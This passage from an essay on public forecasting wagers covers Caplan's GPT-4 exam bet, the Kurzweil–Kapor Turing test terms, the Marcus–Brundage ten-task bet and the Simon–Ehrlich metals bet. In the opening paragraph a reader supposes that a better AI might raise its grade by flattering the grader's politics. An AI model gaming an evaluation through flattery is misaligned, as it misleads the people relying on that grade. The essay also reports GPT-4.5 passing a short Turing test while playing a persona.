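Caplan worried that the model might have seen his earlier blog post, which included the answers, so he tested it on the first midterm for a new course, which had no old exams to learn from. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Caplan called it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. A reader objected that he had taken marks off an answer about universal basic income experiments because it disagreed with his politics. If so, a better AI might raise its grade by learning to flatter him.

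He didn't concede. He thought he still had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck, and pointed out that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to pay. But his forecast had changed a lot. He had originally expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If the AI had a 50% chance of an A on each exam, it would have an 11% chance of getting at least five As in six, so he would have been 89% sure of winning. A 10% to 15% chance of winning corresponds to an AI that gets an A on about nine exams in ten.

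Waiting was reasonable, since Caplan had agreed to six exams and had graded only two. More importantly, he had already written, six years before anyone had to pay, that base rates had clearly failed him and that this software was an exception to his rule about new technologies.

Barnett and Besiroglu conceded their losing bets early. Conceding early lets the winner use the money sooner and spares everyone years of following a question that seems decided. But someone who is paid early should be willing to return the money if the final result goes the other way, and few people think to agree on that.

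### Two hours with a machine

Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test depends entirely on human judges. The winner's charity gets $20,000, and Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, name the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. *A Wager on the Turing Test* describes how they will decide:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor each take or fill a seat on a committee, and the two members choose a third with a view somewhere in between. The Long Now Foundation fills any seat they can't.
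2. The committee appoints three judges, and three people, called foils, whom the judges don't know.
3. Each judge chats by text with the computer and each of the three foils, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial.
4. Each judge says whether each candidate is human. The computer has to fool at least two judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two foils.
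6. The computer must pass both parts, in a session of at least three trials, before the end of 2029.

Kurzweil or a committee member can call a session before 2029 but has to raise the money for it. The foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions.

The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer has to pass, which could decide the bet. If the computer were so convincing that the judges' rankings were pure chance, it would still fail the ranking part in 44% of trials under the rule in step 5, because two of the foils would happen to come out ahead. Over three trials, it would have a 92% chance of passing that part at least once but only an 18% chance of passing it every time. The committee can write more detailed rules, and it should settle this before anyone knows how the computer has done.

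#### Why the studies don't count

In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at a London event that it was human after five-minute chats. Its organizers said it had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) explains that the event did not use the test specified in the wager. Kurzweil would have benefited from a pass, but he found the program inadequate and published a transcript to show why.

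In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported a stronger result. Their participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which one they thought was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time.

That score is higher than a machine indistinguishable from a human would get, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. The wager's interviews last two hours, which gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new or check whether its life story is consistent. The committee would also choose the wager's judges, whereas Jones and Bergen used students and paid online participants. Only a session under the wager's own rules can decide the bet, so no separate study could win it for Kurzweil.

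The studies are still relevant to the forecast because a machine that failed a five-minute test would have little hope of passing a two-hour one, and GPT-4.5 passed the shorter test. Barnett's Metaculus page lists a question on when an AI will pass a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges. In October 2025 the median forecast was May 2029, about seven months before Kurzweil's deadline.

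### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage chose ten tasks from Marcus's earlier proposals for recognizing AGI, leaving out those that need a robot. Brundage wins if the judges decide that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses.

| Task | What a judge would have to decide |
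|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarize it without spoilers | Whether it understood the jokes and motives |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Whether its interpretations are sound |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Whether they match the quality of the *New York Times* |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Which games to use and what counts as the basics |
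| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Whether testing has been thorough enough |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Almost everything |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | Almost everything |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Almost everything |
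| Turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Whether the formal statement matches the original |

The last task requires the least judgment to settle. After complaints that "arbitrary" proofs were too much to ask, Marcus and Brundage limited the test to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the AI must convert correctly. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can work back to by reading a limited number of extra pages, though the page limit was still "TBA".

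Invented legal cases are also easy to detect, but a brief can cite real cases and still be weak. A Nobel-level discovery is even harder to judge, because Nobel committees often wait decades to see which discoveries mattered, and this panel will have a few months.

Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery even if AI can do everything else. At 10 to 1, he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. If the other seven tasks were certain and these three were independent, he would break even if each of the three had a 55% chance. Marcus would gain on average with any chance of winning above 9%, and according to a note added to the terms, readers should not treat the odds as his forecast. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

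In late 2026 the bet still has a year to run, and the judges may take months after that. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%, but AI has changed too much since then for that figure to be a useful guide now. The same page gave AI a 99% chance of answering questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance of converting the proofs. The result will probably depend on whether the panel accepts a book, a screenplay or a discovery, and the terms give the panel very little guidance on how to judge them.

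### Five metals

The most famous bet of this kind needed no judge. In 1980 Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful, publicly challenged people who expected growing populations to exhaust them. He offered to let them choose any raw material and any date more than a year away, and to bet that its inflation-adjusted price would fall by then. Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren.

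Ehrlich's side chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later, they would work out what the same quantities cost, adjusted for inflation. If the total was above $1,000, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was below, they would pay him. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, but Simon's possible loss had no limit.

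The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. The basket lost almost 58% of its real value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Unlike a bet with fixed stakes, this one also measured how wrong the loser was. If the metals had become 1% cheaper, Ehrlich would have owed $10. The size of his cheque suggests that he was wrong by more than a little bad luck would explain, at least about that decade.

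#### How often would Ehrlich have won?

The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), using metal prices since 1900. They found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in more than 60% of the ten-year periods. Simon started at an unusually good time, because commodity prices had risen sharply in the 1970s. A recession then reduced demand, and an international cartel that had kept tin prices high collapsed in 1985.

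Most of these periods overlap, so there are only about ten separate decades of evidence. The count also gives a small rise the same weight as a large fall. Suppose prices rise by 10% in each of two decades and fall by 40% in the third. Ehrlich would win two bets out of three, but metals would end 27% cheaper than they began, as Simon's theory predicts. The study is therefore good evidence that Simon was lucky in his decade, but much weaker evidence that he was wrong about the long run.

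Luck is a weaker excuse for Ehrlich because Simon let him and his colleagues choose the materials and the date. If metal prices were obviously too high in 1980, they could have noticed that too, or chosen a longer period.

### Paid, accurate or right

Simon made the better forecast for 1990 and was paid. No single decade of metal prices could settle the argument about population and resources, although people remember the bet as if it had. Suppose, for illustration, that real metal prices would fall in 50% of decades if Simon's theory is correct and in 30% if Ehrlich's is. The fall in prices that won Simon the bet would then favour his theory by a likelihood ratio of only 5 to 3.

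Caplan's win on the European Union is a more extreme case. He won because the deadline fell a month before Britain left. Someone who predicted in 2008 that Britain would probably leave in early 2020 would have made a very good forecast and could still have lost to him. His win is therefore poor evidence that large countries don't leave the EU.

Alexander also won with a forecast that was partly wrong. He had expected the problems with images to disappear after a few months of research, but by Surge AI's marking they lasted at least a year and a half. The bet gave him three years, so this error did not affect the result. Vitor's forecast was less accurate for June 2025 but more accurate for the first few months.

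The result is even weaker evidence about their theories, because the bet's terms mentioned only the pictures. Alexander thought ordinary progress would be enough, while his critics expected that AI would need some new approach. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as a different kind of system from DALL-E, built into the language model. A critic could call that the new approach, and Alexander the better language model he had predicted.

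Caplan accepted even odds on his exam bet, which shows only that he thought he would probably win. His remark about an even mix of As and Bs is better evidence of how well he forecast, because it implies he was 89% confident of winning, and GPT-4 soon made that confidence look excessive.

### Losers who object

Ehrlich paid promptly and didn't change his mind. He told the journalist John Tierney, who wrote about the bet in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1990, that Simon was like a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going fine as he passes the tenth floor. He argued afterwards that metal prices had little to do with the state of the environment.

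Caplan's "bettor's oath", which Metaculus reproduces, rules out this sort of complaint. It commits him to admit defeat, pay at once and never protest that he was "really right". He has to state any reservations when he makes the bet. He also promises not to shame a loser, since someone who bets has more honour than the many who only talk. He gives a 3% chance that something in the oath is wrong.

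The oath is good manners, but it is too strict as a rule about evidence. Barnett discovered what was wrong with his benchmark only after he was losing, and readers learned more from his explanation than they would have if he had paid silently. He had also conceded. A loser who pays and then explains why the proxy was bad is doing something useful, as long as the explanation isn't a way to avoid changing their mind about anything.

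Timing is a clue to which of these is happening. In June 2022, three years before GPT-4o drew the five pictures, Marcus wrote that success on particular prompts wouldn't show a general ability. He also stayed out of the bet because he thought it was a bad one. His objection would be just as valid if Alexander had lost, since failing on five prompts wouldn't have proved a general inability either.

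Cowen's case is less clear. After losing a bet to Caplan on US unemployment, he complained that the end of a bet becomes about "the relative status of the people in question". Readers of Caplan (2016) called this sour grapes, and one said he would have taken the complaint more seriously before the loss. Cowen had opposed the idea of a duty to bet since 2009, but mainly for other reasons. Another reader noted that, at the odds Cowen got, the bet was worth taking if he had about a 9% chance of being right, so losing should hardly have troubled him. Some readers also thought Caplan had gloated, which gives some support to Cowen's complaint about status.

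A loser who says the bet was about the wrong thing can be asked to name the right thing and bet on it. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed such a bet, offering Simon $1,000 on each of 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, saying that he made predictions about human welfare, such as life expectancy, and not about the physical environment. He compared betting on the environment to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' times.

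Both men's objections were reasonable. Ehrlich cared about damage to nature, and cheap tungsten doesn't rule that out. Simon could accept all 15 of Ehrlich's forecasts and still believe that people would live longer and better. But Ehrlich had chosen the metals himself, and his objection would have been more convincing if he had raised it in 1980. He had agreed then that metal prices were a fair test of whether the world was running out of metals, so he should have changed his mind on that narrower question.

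A complaint about the result is easiest to judge if the bettors wrote down beforehand how a loss would change their views. Christiano did this for the Olympiad, giving the probabilities he would move to if an AI won gold. Nora could write that if no lorry makes the trip by 2030, she will add five years to her estimate for European freight. Tom could write that one publicity trip wouldn't change his mind but fifty paid trips in a month would. Nora would have good reason to object if he said this only after losing.
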